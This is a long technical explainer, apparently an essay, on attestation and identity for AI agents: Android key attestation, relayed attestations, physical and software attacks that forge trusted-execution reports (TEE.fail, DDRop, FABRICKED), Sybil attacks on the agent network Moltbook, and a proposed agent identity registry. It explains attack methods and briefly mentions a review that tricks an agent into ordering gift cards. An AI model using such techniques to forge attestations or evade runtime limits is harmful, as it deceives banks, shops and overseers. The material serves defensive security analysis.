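1. Each phone generates a permanent key pair in its secure hardware. The manufacturer reads out the public key and sends it to Google, while the private key stays in the phone.
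2. When the phone first goes online, it generates new attestation keys and asks Google to certify them. It signs this request with the permanent private key.
3. Google checks the signature and returns certificates that are generally valid for up to two months.
4. The phone assigns a different attestation key to each app, and asks for new certificates when the old ones expire or run out.

The factory no longer holds any private attestation keys, so it can't leak them. Google can also revoke a single phone's key without affecting thousands of others. If a phone model has a security flaw, Google can stop issuing certificates to phones with the flawed software and resume once their owners install an update.

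Google splits the work between servers to protect privacy. The server that identifies the phone doesn't have access to the new attestation keys, so Google can't match a key to the phone that requested it, according to Bires.

This privacy makes it harder for the shop to count phones. If one phone opens two accounts in the shop's app, the shop might notice that the same attestation key signed both certificates, but the phone replaces that key regularly. Newer certificate chains can include the approximate number of certificates Google issued to the phone in the past 30 days. A number far above average may indicate abuse, but a normal number doesn't rule out abuse, because one attestation key can sign for many accounts.

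Android's specification defines a temporary identifier that would do better:

*U* = the first 128 bits of HMAC(*secret*; *T*, *C*, *R*)

HMAC is a fingerprint that nobody can compute without the secret, which never leaves the phone's trusted environment. *T* is the number of the current 30-day period, *C* identifies the app and *R* indicates a recent reset. The shop's app would get the same value for every account opened on a phone in that period, unless someone reset the phone. Another shop's app would get a different value. Dana could buy a second pair in the next period without being recognised. Android restricts this identifier to specially privileged apps, so an ordinary shop can't use it.

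*Aegon* (2026) takes a similar approach for AI agents that run on phones. The agent signs a receipt for each piece of web content it reads, and each publisher sees a different pseudonym for the phone. But the pseudonym comes from a key that the phone can replace, so the publisher would need some other way to limit each phone to one pseudonym.

### The phones left on the old root

Google introduced remote provisioning as an option in Android 12, and Bires expected it to become compulsory in Android 13. That took longer than planned, and Google's documentation is inconsistent about the date. According to the Android Open Source Project's page, Android 15 requires remote provisioning, but according to Google's guide for app developers, it was still optional in Android 15 and is the only method supported on phones launched with Android 16. Whether an older model uses it depends on how the phone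 left the factory, and updating to Android 16 doesn't turn a factory key into a remotely provisioned one.

In February 2026 Google began moving remotely provisioned phones to a new root key, and they have used only that key since 10 April. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* warns that any service that hasn't added the new root now rejects most modern Android phones. Phones with factory keys stay on the old root indefinitely, so services have to trust both. Google's current certificate for the old root is valid until March 2042.

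The change gives the shop an easy way to tell the two groups apart. If a new attestation ends at the old root, its key came from a factory and might be a leaked copy. The shop could ask those customers for a second form of evidence before a limited release. A-SIT Plus says services that need high assurance can reasonably prefer or even require remote provisioning, but points out that many factory keys were never exposed. Requiring remote provisioning would mostly affect people with older phones.

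Phone models launched before Android 7.0 generally have no hardware attestation. A manufacturer without Google's certification can use its own root, and Google makes no promises about that root. According to GrapheneOS, some cheap phones also shipped with broken attestation, although Play Integrity still accepts them.

### A true answer from the wrong phone

Remote provisioning doesn't prevent a relay attack, because the attacker doesn't need a stolen key. The clean phone responds to the shop's challenge with an accurate attestation of itself, but the shop thinks it describes another device.

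*Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) described this problem for computers with a TPM and named it the cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Alice wants to know whether her computer is safe. Malware on it forwards her questions to a TPM in the attacker's machine, and the replies show a healthy system. The manufacturer's certificate proves that the replies come from a genuine TPM, but not that this TPM is inside Alice's computer.

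Parno used formal logic to find the faulty step. Alice trusts her computer's physical security, so she would be right to trust a TPM inside it. The computer reports that TPM *M* is inside, and she concludes that *M* and the computer are both trustworthy. But *M* is really in the attacker's machine, so the same rules also imply that her computer is untrustworthy. The contradiction comes from accepting the computer's own report of which TPM it contains:

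computer *C* reports that *M* is in *C* → *M* is in *C*

More privacy can make this worse. Parno notes that Direct Anonymous Attestation deliberately hides which TPM answered, and so allows the attack.

Le Guevel (2026), of the security company Quarkslab, showed in August that an Android app on a modified phone can present a genuine attestation from an unmodified phone, without anyone breaking into the secure hardware.

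The shop has no leaked key to revoke in this case. One clean phone could also answer checks for many accounts. At ten seconds each, 500 checks would take about 83 minutes. Google says Play Integrity now changes a phone's verdict when it finds evidence of excessive activity. That should make such a burst risky, but a reseller could spread the work over several phones and a few days. Google also acknowledges that a phone with only a basic verdict may be acting as a proxy for another device, such as a virtual copy of Android.

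### Tying the answer to one phone

Timing a TPM's answer could not reliably show whether it had been relayed in 2008, because TPMs took half a second or more to sign and the time varied. Light can travel nearly four times around the Earth in half a second, so a relayed answer's extra travel time was too small to distinguish from that variation. Phones are faster, but a shop that reaches them over mobile networks also has to allow for irregular delays. *Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink et al., 2011) returned to the problem of checking that a TPM is nearby, for public kiosks where the user is standing at the machine.

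Parno preferred a special port that connects directly to the TPM or, failing that, a fingerprint of the TPM's key printed on the computer's case. Alice could compare the printed fingerprint with the key used in the response. Both ideas need a trustworthy person next to the machine. In the shop's case, the only person next to the phone is the customer, who may be running the relay.

The shop can still make a relay more laborious by requiring the attested key to sign every later order. The private key can't leave the clean phone, so the reseller would have to keep that phone available and relay each order through it. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* acknowledges that an attacker can use a key without extracting it, so Android lets an app require a fingerprint scan or a button press for each signature. The attestation can show that the key has this condition, which I-HITL uses for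 every approval. A reseller can put his own finger on the clean phone, but doing so for five hundred orders is tedious. Requiring a person to approve each signature would also stop Dana's agent from buying the shoes while she sleeps.

Another option is pinning, which GrapheneOS recommends. The service pairs with one phone and afterwards accepts new attestations only from that phone's hardware, so an attacker can't take over the account with a key leaked from another phone. This works well if an employer hands out the phones or a bank pairs them at a branch. But if the reseller relays the first registration to a clean phone, the shop pins that phone and keeps accepting its attestations.

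Some phones can also attest to their serial number or IMEI, the number that identifies a phone to mobile networks. An employer can check the number against its purchase records and reject answers from phones it didn't buy. The shop has no record of which phone belongs to Dana, and collecting these permanent numbers from all its customers would let it match their purchases with other shops' records.

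### How many apps ask

A service gets this protection only if it requests an attestation, and most apps don't seem to. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) examined 125,421 Android apps downloaded in April 2025. The set combined apps with at least a million downloads, apps whose package names suggested banking, cryptocurrency or government, a sample of games, and a random sample.

They first built small test apps with and without Play Integrity and its predecessor, SafetyNet, to find strings of text that remain after developers scramble their code. They then searched all the apps for these strings. Roughly 90% contained no sign of either system:

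| Category | Apps | Neither system | SafetyNet only | Play Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 69,312 | 86.7% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 89.7% | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Government | 814 | 87.2% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| Games | 20,000 | 95.0% | 3.7% | 1.2% |

The last column includes apps with both systems. SafetyNet had already shut down in January 2025, so apps that refer only to it get no working verdict. These apps either never relied on it for anything important or let users in when the check fails.

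MacDonald and Herwig next decompiled the 7,334 apps with signs of Play Integrity, reconstructing readable code from the finished programs, and found code that calls the service in 6,281. By their counts, 142 of these apps called it only from the developer's own code, 1,721 only through outside libraries, and the rest through both. The most common library was Google's login service, Firebase Authentication. A library may use the verdict to protect its maker's servers, which helps the shop only if its orders depend on that library.

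Banking apps that don't call Play Integrity don't appear to make up for it with other checks. Among them, 51.6% look for signs that the phone has been rooted, compared with 86.0% of the banking apps that do call it.

Each app counts equally in these shares, whether it is abandoned or opened by millions of people every day. More than half the government apps had not been updated in over two and a half years. The study also left out phone makers' own systems, as well as apps that check key attestation directly. Such apps are probably rare too, since *KeyDroid* (2025) found that Android apps request attestation for only 0.98% of the keys they create. MacDonald and Herwig could see only the apps, so they couldn't tell how many of the services behind them check the verdict before accepting an order.

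## Attested cloud servers: the TEE.fail attack

Dana may prefer an agent that runs on a server, so that it can buy the shoes while her phone is off. Her phone's attestation wouldn't cover that server, but many cloud servers can produce their own using a trusted execution environment. This is a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs statements about that program. Ganesan's highest level of key protection, AL3, requires an agent to run in one.

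Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind cloud companies rent out. In all three, the processor encrypts the protected data in memory, so even the cloud company's administrators should see only scrambled data.

### Releasing a key to a known program

Suppose Dana's bank is willing to give her agent a payment key that lets it charge her card without asking her each time. The agent's runtime, the program that calls the language model and carries out its decisions, blocks any payment above $200. The bank's auditors have read version 4.2 of the runtime, and the bank wants to give the key only to that version.

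1. The operator loads the runtime into a protected virtual machine. The processor computes a measurement *M*, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) defines as a hash of the initial code and configuration.
2. The runtime generates a key pair and keeps the private key in its encrypted memory.
3. The bank sends a nonce *n*. The runtime asks the processor for a report that contains *M* and a fingerprint of *n* and the runtime's public key.
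4. The processor signs the report with its attestation key.
5. The bank follows the certificates back to Intel or AMD, compares *M* with the hash of version 4.2, and recomputes the fingerprint.
6. The bank encrypts the payment key with the runtime's public key and sends it.

If the operator raises the limit to $2,000, *M* changes and the bank doesn't release the payment key. The operator also can't get the payment key by loading version 4.2 and copying the bank's reply from the network, because only the private key inside the virtual machine can decrypt that reply.

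The bank also has to know which code produces a given hash. It can build version 4.2 from source and compute *M* itself, but it may not be able to do the same for the software underneath. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 comparison of cloud companies by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that Google publishes its startup firmware for these machines as a compiled program without source code. On Microsoft's Azure, the processor measures a layer of Microsoft's software, and a virtual TPM managed by that layer records measurements of the customer's own system. The bank has to trust Google or Microsoft for these parts.

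### What the hash leaves out

The processor measures what the operator loads at the start, and much of what determines an agent's behaviour arrives later.

| Part of the agent | Does *M* cover it? |
|---|---|
| The runtime's code, including the $200 limit | Yes |
| The standing instructions to the model | Only if the operator loads them with the runtime |
| Dana's request and the web pages the agent reads | No, they arrive later |
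| A language model on the same server | Only if the operator has the model file measured too |
| A language model at another company | No, *M* can cover at most the address the runtime calls |
| What the agent decides to do | No |

If a product review tricks the agent into ordering gift cards, the $200 limit still holds, because the runtime enforces it in ordinary code that the bank has checked. Attestation is therefore most useful for rules that the runtime enforces regardless of the model's output. If the operator had only put the limit in a prompt loaded at the start, the hash would cover that prompt too, but the model might still exceed the limit.

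### Linking a purchase to the machine

Dana and the bank may later disagree about a purchase. The runtime can keep a signed log of each action, who authorised it and its outcome, but a dishonest operator could run altered software that writes a false log. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes tying each log entry to an attestation of the machine, using the roles that Birkholz and colleagues define in RFC 9334.

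The machine computes a fingerprint of the recorded outcome and includes it, with a fresh nonce, in a report signed by its TPM. A reviewer then reaches two separate verdicts. The verdict on the action, based on the log, is authorised, unauthorised or impossible to determine. The verdict on the machine's state, based on the report, is "attested" (it matches the approved state), "contested" (it differs) or "expired" (the evidence is out of date). If Dana approved the purchase but the operator had secretly switched to a cheaper model, the verdicts would be "authorised" and "contested".

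Sokolov tried this on one computer with four cases:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved state and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different fingerprint where the model's should be | Contested |
| An old report in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| A false outcome attached to a valid report | Rejected |

The test shows that the pieces work together, but it provides little evidence of security. Sokolov used a software imitation of a TPM, an invented log entry, and a made-up fingerprint instead of a real model file. The design stops someone from replacing the outcome after the machine has signed it, but not from recording a false one. To rule that out, the reviewer has to know that the measured runtime logs outcomes accurately. The reviewer generally can't check the outcome by running the model again, because most models choose their words partly at random.

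### Reading encrypted memory

The bank and Sokolov's reviewer both depend on an attestation key that the machine's owner can't extract. In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted such keys from fully updated Intel servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

Chuang and colleagues built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the computer and lets an outside instrument record the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but they used tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated second-hand instruments. They tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and AMD's Zen 5 processors, both of which use DDR5, the current type of server memory.

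The recorded traffic was encrypted, but these processors use deterministic encryption. As long as the encryption key stays the same, the same value at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer who sees the same encrypted text twice at one address knows that the value was the same both times, but not what it was.

This is enough to steal a signing key. To make a signature, the processor picks a secret, single-use number *k* and works through it a few bits at a time, fetching an entry from a table for each piece. If each piece is four bits long, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit *k* takes 64 fetches. Chuang and colleagues worked out what each entry looks like in scrambled form, then recovered *k* piece by piece by watching which entries the processor fetched.

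Anyone who knows *k* can calculate the private key *d* from a single signature (*r*, *s*):

*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) ÷ *r* (mod *q*)

Here *h* is the hash of the signed message and *q* is a public constant. The formula is standard for this type of signature, so *k* has to stay secret.

Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. But it could protect only up to 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte on servers. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update.

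### False reports from Intel and Nvidia machines

The stolen Intel key certifies a machine's other attestation keys. With it, Chuang and colleagues could certify their own keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. The key came from a machine that Intel rated "UpToDate", its highest status. According to the Ritual employee's comparison, a forged TDX report passed verification with the same status even though its measurements were nonsense.

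A dishonest operator could use such a key to send Dana's bank a report with the hash of version 4.2. The bank would check the signatures, find nothing wrong, and encrypt the payment key for a program with no protection. As with a leaked phone key, the bank would learn of the problem only if the key were revoked.

Many AI models run on Nvidia graphics chips, which have their own attestation system. Chuang and colleagues used Parno's cuckoo attack against it, presenting a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Once they had forged the Intel report, nothing reliable tied the chip to the machine, so they didn't have to break the chip. They ran a language model's chat interface without protection, and it still passed Nvidia's check.

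On AMD's processors, the researchers took signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, though they didn't extract the attestation key. They did this despite a new AMD feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software but not from someone who reads the memory's wires. So an operator might be able to get Dana's payment key without forging anything. He could run the genuine version 4.2, receive the key from the bank, and try to read it from the memory traffic when the runtime uses it.

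Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that keeps contracts private with a master key shared by all of its validating machines. They extracted one machine's private key and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network.

### Attacks "out of scope"

Intel (2025) responded that its protections are not meant to cover physical attacks of this type, as it had said of two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

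This is a reasonable answer for a large cloud company's data centre. Google's sites have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. If the operator of Dana's agent rents a virtual machine there, he can't get to the hardware. A technician could, and the Ritual employee estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes, but the technician would have to smuggle in equipment, attach it to a running server and get the data out without a colleague noticing. The cloud company would also lose a lot of business if customers found out.

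The answer fails when the operator owns the server, because he has a reason to lie and as much time as he wants with a machine that nobody guards against him. Many blockchain projects had used trusted execution environments to avoid trusting operators, and let any machine join that presented a valid attestation. Chuang and colleagues point out that the chip makers exclude exactly this situation.

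The bank can't easily tell the two cases apart. An ordinary TDX report shows that a genuine Intel processor signed it, but not whether the processor is in a guarded building or a reseller's garage. If the bank accepts reports from any Intel server, an attacker can deceive it with a key stolen from the worst-guarded one, however secure the other data centres are. An honest operator who pays for a secure cloud server also can't use an ordinary report to prove that the server is physically secure.

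### A $159 board and attacks without one

WireTap and Battering RAM, both from 2025, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. Like TEE.fail, WireTap recorded encrypted traffic, at a cost of about $1,000. Battering RAM's interposer cost under $50. It could change what the processor read by making two addresses lead to the same place in memory (Keysight, 2025), a method that DDR5 blocks.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes another way to interfere with DDR5. An interposer discards selected writes, so an old value stays in memory. The processor accepts the old value because the encryption doesn't check freshness (whether a value is the latest one written). *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that this is the first attack to both read and alter protected data on an up-to-date TDX system.

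| Attack | Memory | Systems affected | Cost of equipment | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | SGX | About $1,000 | The attacker gets a key that signs SGX reports |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under $50 | The attacker can falsify SEV-SNP reports |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | The attacker gets a key that signs SGX and TDX reports |
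| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | A genuine processor signs a false TDX measurement |

With DDRop, an operator could start an altered runtime and overwrite its measurement with the hash of version 4.2. The processor would then sign the false measurement with its own key. No key has leaked, so there is no stolen key to look for. TDX has an optional stricter mode that protects one customer's memory from another's, but De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode doesn't stop attackers from forging the measurements of their own virtual machines.

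A locked data centre also offers slightly less protection against DDRop than against TEE.fail. The TEE.fail equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which someone might notice. The DDRop board runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, after which the attacker works entirely in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues consider a rogue technician, someone who tampers with a server during delivery, and a government that demands access.

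Other attacks from 2026 need no physical access, so the chip makers can't dismiss them in the same way. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde changed how an AMD server routes data internally, so that its security processor proceeded as if it had set up the protections when it hadn't. They could then read and alter a protected virtual machine and forge its reports. *Mior* (2026) gets similar results by routing the security processor's data to a device the attacker controls. Both attacks require control of the host's system software, but SEV-SNP is supposed to protect against an attacker who has that control.

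AMD can often fix flaws like these with new firmware, and a service can refuse reports from servers that haven't installed it. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the secret seed from which AMD's older EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Someone with the seed could sign reports that list newer firmware than the machine has. The seed is built into the chip, so an update can't replace it after a leak.

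Intel's TDX has had software flaws too. A joint review by Intel and Microsoft confirmed six vulnerabilities. Three of them broke TDX's core protections, in some cases by letting an attacker forge attestation data.

### Proof that a server is in a known data centre

A lasting fix for the physical attacks would need new hardware that encrypts data differently on each write and detects stale data. Until then, a service can check who has custody of the machine. Each processor has a permanent identifier, and a data-centre owner can sign a list of identifiers for the processors it controls. *Mind the Gap* introduces one such scheme and describes it as combining two roots of trust, the chip maker and the data-centre operator.

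*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) shows how this defeats a stolen key. Suppose a reseller extracts a key from processor 881 in his garage, forges a report, and attaches a cloud company's published certificate for processor 204. The chip maker's certificate ties the stolen key to processor 881, so the bank sees that the numbers differ and rejects the report. Sakurai's prototype adds about five milliseconds to the check. If the cloud company sells a server, it can revoke that server's certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

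Other schemes differ mainly in who vouches for the machine:

| Scheme | Who vouches | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD certifies a key for a registered cloud company | Covers only SEV-SNP, and AMD intends it for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Covers only SGX and TDX |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages the machine | A prototype, tested on an emulator for Arm's version |
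| Data Center Execution Assurance | The data-centre operator, through a TPM | The TPM adds 300 to 550 milliseconds and can have flaws of its own |
| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations that inspect machines in person | Somebody has to witness each processor |

Intel is still introducing its scheme. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), published in July, gives a draft format for the owner's statement. Intel has also released the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers, according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on the company's forum.

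What a bank can ask for today depends on the cloud company. In the Ritual employee's comparison, Azure signs a statement that a virtual machine is running in Azure. AWS signs the attestations of its Nitro system, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory the way Intel and AMD do, so the customer must trust AWS completely. Google had no such signature for ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines, though it was reportedly working on one. The hosting company OVH had none either.

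A commenter asked whether the comparison meant that trusted execution environments don't work and people should simply trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that physical custody is the gap in attestation, and that these companies can fill it today. The commenter is right that the bank ends up trusting the cloud company to guard its machines, which the technology was supposed to avoid. But the bank still doesn't have to trust the operator of Dana's agent, about whom it knows much less.

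Knowing which data centre a server is in can also help with a weakness in the connection. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection meant for one attested server to a compromised machine without the customer noticing, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the encrypted connection, and none prevented the diversion. Sakurai argues that a diversion does little harm if the other machine runs the same approved software and is also in a guarded building. This assumes that secrets leak only through physical attacks, and *FABRICKED* and *Mior* call that assumption into question. An operator who rents a whole server, and so controls its system software, might be able to carry out an attack that needs no physical access,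 even in a guarded data centre.

A proof of location also identifies the machine's owner, which for a rented server is the cloud company, not the customer. A reseller could rent five hundred virtual machines, load version 4.2 into each, and send them all to buy shoes, and every attestation would be true. The shop couldn't use the processor's identifier to work out how many customers it was dealing with, because a cloud company runs many customers' virtual machines on one processor and may spread one customer's machines across many processors.

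## One identity per chip: Moltbook and the Agent Identity Registry

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote on each other's posts. At the end of January 2026 it had 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, a February 2026 report by the cloud-security company Wiz, found that the site's database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner.

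Moltbook set no limit on how fast anyone could register agents, so a short looping program could create millions of them. The site also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one by sending an ordinary web request. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

The figure of 17,000 is approximate because it counts owner records, and one person may have had several. Claiming an agent also seems to have been a separate step from registering it, so some agents may have had no owner on record. A handful of owners could have registered most of the agents, which the average would not show. Still, nothing suggests that the site had anywhere near 1.5 million independent participants.

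Moltbook's authentication failed as well. Its web pages contained a database key, and because the site lacked the usual access rules, anyone with that key could read and change the whole database, including every agent's API key. A stranger could have posted as any agent. Moltbook fixed this within hours of hearing from Wiz. The fix protected the API keys, but one owner could still inflate the number of agents by holding 88 keys, or a million.

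### Testing strangers with puzzles

Moltbook could have made each new agent solve a computing puzzle before joining, which would have slowed the loop without requiring identity documents. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that such tests achieve little.

Two strangers can prove from a distance that they are different only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. A puzzle tries to create such a task. The service sends a random number *y*, and the applicant has to find values *x* and *z* for which

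hash(*x* | *y* | *z*) ends in *n* binary zeros

Nobody can predict a hash, so the applicant has to keep guessing. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, but the service can check the answer with a single calculation.

The puzzle must be easy enough for the slowest computer that the site wants to admit. Suppose that computer needs one minute, and the site allows exactly that. If the site tests all applicants in the same minute, a reseller with a machine eight times as fast can solve eight puzzles and join as eight agents. In general, a party with ρ times the minimum resources can pass as ρ parties, rounded down. A harder puzzle doesn't help, because it shuts out Dana's phone long before it stops the reseller, and the ratio between them stays the same.

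Now suppose the site tests each applicant on arrival, as nearly every real site would. The reseller solves a puzzle, gets an account, and uses the same machine for the next one. At eight accounts a minute, he has 11,520 after a day. Even someone with the slowest computer, at one a minute, could get 1,440. Only time limits the total, so Douceur concludes that if a site tests applicants at different times, one party can pose as any number of them.

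If the site instead accepted anyone whom three members vouched for, the reseller's first three accounts could vouch for any number of others. Honest members can also be fooled if they each choose when to test newcomers. With 30 such members, even someone with the slowest computer could show a different name to each group of three and gain ten identities, each with three sincere vouchers.

A service could in theory avoid all this by testing everybody at once and making sure that no attacker had much more computing power than an ordinary user. Douceur considers neither condition realistic in a large system. Storage is slightly better than computing power as a test, because the service can ask each identity to keep a large file and check later that the file is still there. But the test works only if the file fills most of the disk, which leaves honest users little room for anything else.

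These results apply when no central authority vouches for identities. Douceur mentions a system of the time that tied machines to keys in their hardware, and accepts that such systems may stop the attack. He adds that they do so by relying on the company behind the keys, which then acts as an implicit central authority.

### How three false buyers make a good seller

False identities can be used to fake a reputation as well as to fill a membership list. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent that registers identities A, B and C and uses them to praise its own identity D. Another agent that looks up D before a deal finds what appear to be several satisfied partners.

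Suppose Dana's agent is looking for second-hand shoes, and a seller, D, has cheated six of its ten real customers. If the score is the share of good reports, D has 4 ÷ 10 = 40%. If A, B and C then each report 20 good purchases, D's score rises to 64 ÷ 70 = 91%.

The reputation service could limit each identity to one report. D would then need 50 false buyers to reach 90%, because (4 + 50) ÷ (10 + 50) = 0.9. If identities are free, D's operator can create those 50 in a few seconds. If the service knew that all 50 belonged to the operator, it could discard their reports, and the score would fall back to 40%. Reid and colleagues therefore want each agent's identity to be traceable to a verified person or organisation.

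If identities are easy to obtain, D can also abandon a bad record and return as E. Reid and colleagues note that language models summarising the reports tend to give praise more weight than criticism, which makes false praise more effective. They found no reputation system in use in August 2026 that dealt with both problems.

Moltbook had its own reputation system, called karma. One agent in the exposed database, KingMolt, had a karma score of 502,223 and 18 followers. The score may have been genuine, but someone could also have produced it with a loop of false accounts or by editing the database directly.

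### A registry that counts chips

Drake's *Agent Identity Registry System* (2026) proposes the kind of authority that is needed under Douceur's argument. In version 05 of the draft, published in October, a registry gives each agent a permanent identity and, at the two highest assurance levels, requires the agent to have its own physical chip or token.

The design copies the domain name system, in which one organisation keeps the master list for an ending such as ".com" and many companies sell names with that ending. A single registry would hold the list of agents' identities. Competing registrars would check applicants' hardware and issue credentials. A governance body would approve the registrars and decide which chip makers' certificates to accept. The shop would read an agent's credential and apply its own policy.

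An identity looks like "id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg", with 20 consonants that the registry picks at random. Identities are deliberately dull because basic ones are free, and if some spelled a word or resembled a famous number, people would register thousands and keep the best. Operators who want a readable name for their agent can get one separately, possibly for a fee.

Drake divides identities into five tiers:

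| Tier | Where the key is | Protection against copying | One physical unit per identity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | In a physical or firmware TPM with its maker's certificate | Strong | Yes |
| Portable | In a smart card or security token, such as a YubiKey | Strong | Yes |
| Enclave | In a secure part of a processor, such as Apple's Secure Enclave | Strong if the vendor attests to it, otherwise only the applicant's word | No |
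| Virtual | In a virtual TPM or a cloud company's key service | Depends on the cloud company | No |
| Declared | In ordinary software | None from hardware | No |

Ganesan's four levels of key protection put a TPM and Apple's Secure Enclave together at AL2, because malware can't copy a key out of either. Drake separates them because only the TPM lets a service count distinct chips. To guard against key theft, a service can use Ganesan's ranking, but a shop that limits each customer to one pair of shoes needs the last column of this table.

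### Protected keys that aren't scarce

A virtual TPM is a program that imitates a TPM for a virtual machine. The cloud company can create one for each virtual machine it creates, so a reseller who rents five hundred machines gets five hundred virtual TPMs, each of which may protect its key very well.

Enclaves are real hardware, but one device can often generate many keys. Although the registry can reject a key that is already registered, it has no way to check whether a new key comes from a new phone or from one that has already registered a different key. Drake applies the same reasoning to the hardware vaults that companies use for important keys, since one expensive machine may have many separate partitions.

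On Apple devices, Drake's registrar doesn't verify that the key is in the enclave. It accepts the first key the applicant presents and afterwards checks only for the same key. Drake acknowledges that a software key could pass this test, and tells services not to treat the enclave tier alone as proof that a key resists copying.

Under this rule, an agent in an attested cloud virtual machine might reach AL3, the top of Ganesan's scale, and still get only an enclave or virtual identity from the registry. Its operator could reach the portable tier by attaching a security token to its own server, but most cloud customers can't plug anything into the machines they rent.

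The registry also doesn't solve the problem of the honest operator with ten thousand customers. Drake assigns identities to accountable actors and doesn't expect every running copy of an agent to have its own. The operator would have to buy ten thousand tokens to give each customer a separate scarce identity, just as a reseller would.

### Enrolling a TPM

Each TPM contains a secret seed from which it can derive the same keys whenever software requests them. One is the endorsement key, for which the chip's maker signs a certificate. The endorsement key decrypts messages but doesn't sign them, so an agent also needs a signing key. The registrar then needs proof that both keys are in the same chip.

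If Dana's agent runs on her laptop, enrolment works like this:

1. The laptop sends the maker's certificate for its endorsement key. The registrar follows the chain of signatures to a maker on the approved list, and refuses the sovereign tier to any TPM it knows to be virtual.
2. The registrar picks a random secret *r*, encrypts it with the endorsement public key and sends it with a nonce. The chip decrypts *r* internally and answers with a nonce of its own. Chip and registrar each compute a session key *K* from *r* and the two nonces. The laptop's other software sees neither *r* nor *K*.
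3. The registrar sends a command, authenticated with *K*, that makes the chip derive its endorsement key afresh from the seed. The chip returns the public key with an HMAC made with *K*. The registrar checks the HMAC and compares the key with the one in the certificate.
4. A second command makes the chip create the signing key from a fixed template, under which the private key can't leave the chip. The registrar checks another HMAC.
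5. The registrar computes a fingerprint *f* = SHA-256(endorsement public key) and submits it to the registry. The registry refuses if *f* already belongs to another identity or arrived earlier with a different signing key. Otherwise it creates the new identity.

The HMACs stop Dana, or malware on her laptop, from substituting a signing key made by ordinary software. Only the chip that decrypted *r* can compute the HMACs, which cover the public key and the conditions under which the chip created it.

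Step 3 is needed even though the registrar already has a certificate, because many TPMs have several certified endorsement keys, for different algorithms. If registrars accepted whichever key the owner offered, a chip with two of them could get two identities. The command makes each chip always derive the same one of its keys. In the May version of the draft, which lacked this step, Drake allowed certificates for either of two algorithms and computed the fingerprint from the key presented, so a chip with both could apparently have enrolled twice.

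The procedure is simpler for security tokens. The token signs a fresh challenge, and the manufacturer's attestation of the signing key includes the token's serial number. The fingerprint is the hash of a short string such as "piv:yubico:26877085".

To use the identity, the agent signs a new challenge from the registrar and receives an access token that lasts about five minutes. The shop checks that the token comes from the right registrar and that the chip's key signed the request. This signature must cover the body of the request, which would contain the order for the shoes. Signing the body is optional in Web Bot Auth.

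### Once per chip, for ever

The registry never releases a chip's fingerprint, so a reseller who ruins one identity's reputation can't close that identity, wipe the chip and enrol it again under a new name. One identity may have several chips, such as those in Dana's laptop and backup token, but they share its record, so extra chips don't give it extra votes.

Under this rule, even an honest user like Dana permanently loses control of the identity if she loses her only chip. Drake offers no recovery by email or passport, because a thief could claim to have lost a device and use the same process.

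Permanent reservation also makes leaked keys and relays, the two attacks that worked well against phones, less effective. A key extracted from one TPM gives the thief only one identity. A reseller can still relay the registrar's commands to a friend's laptop, but this uses up the laptop's chip, so each additional identity requires another chip.

A thief who stole a chip maker's certificate-signing key would do far more damage, because he could certify any number of fake chips. The governance body could then declare that maker's certificates unsafe. Every identity that depended on them, including those with genuine chips, would lose its tier until its owner qualified again.

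### The price of 10,000 identities

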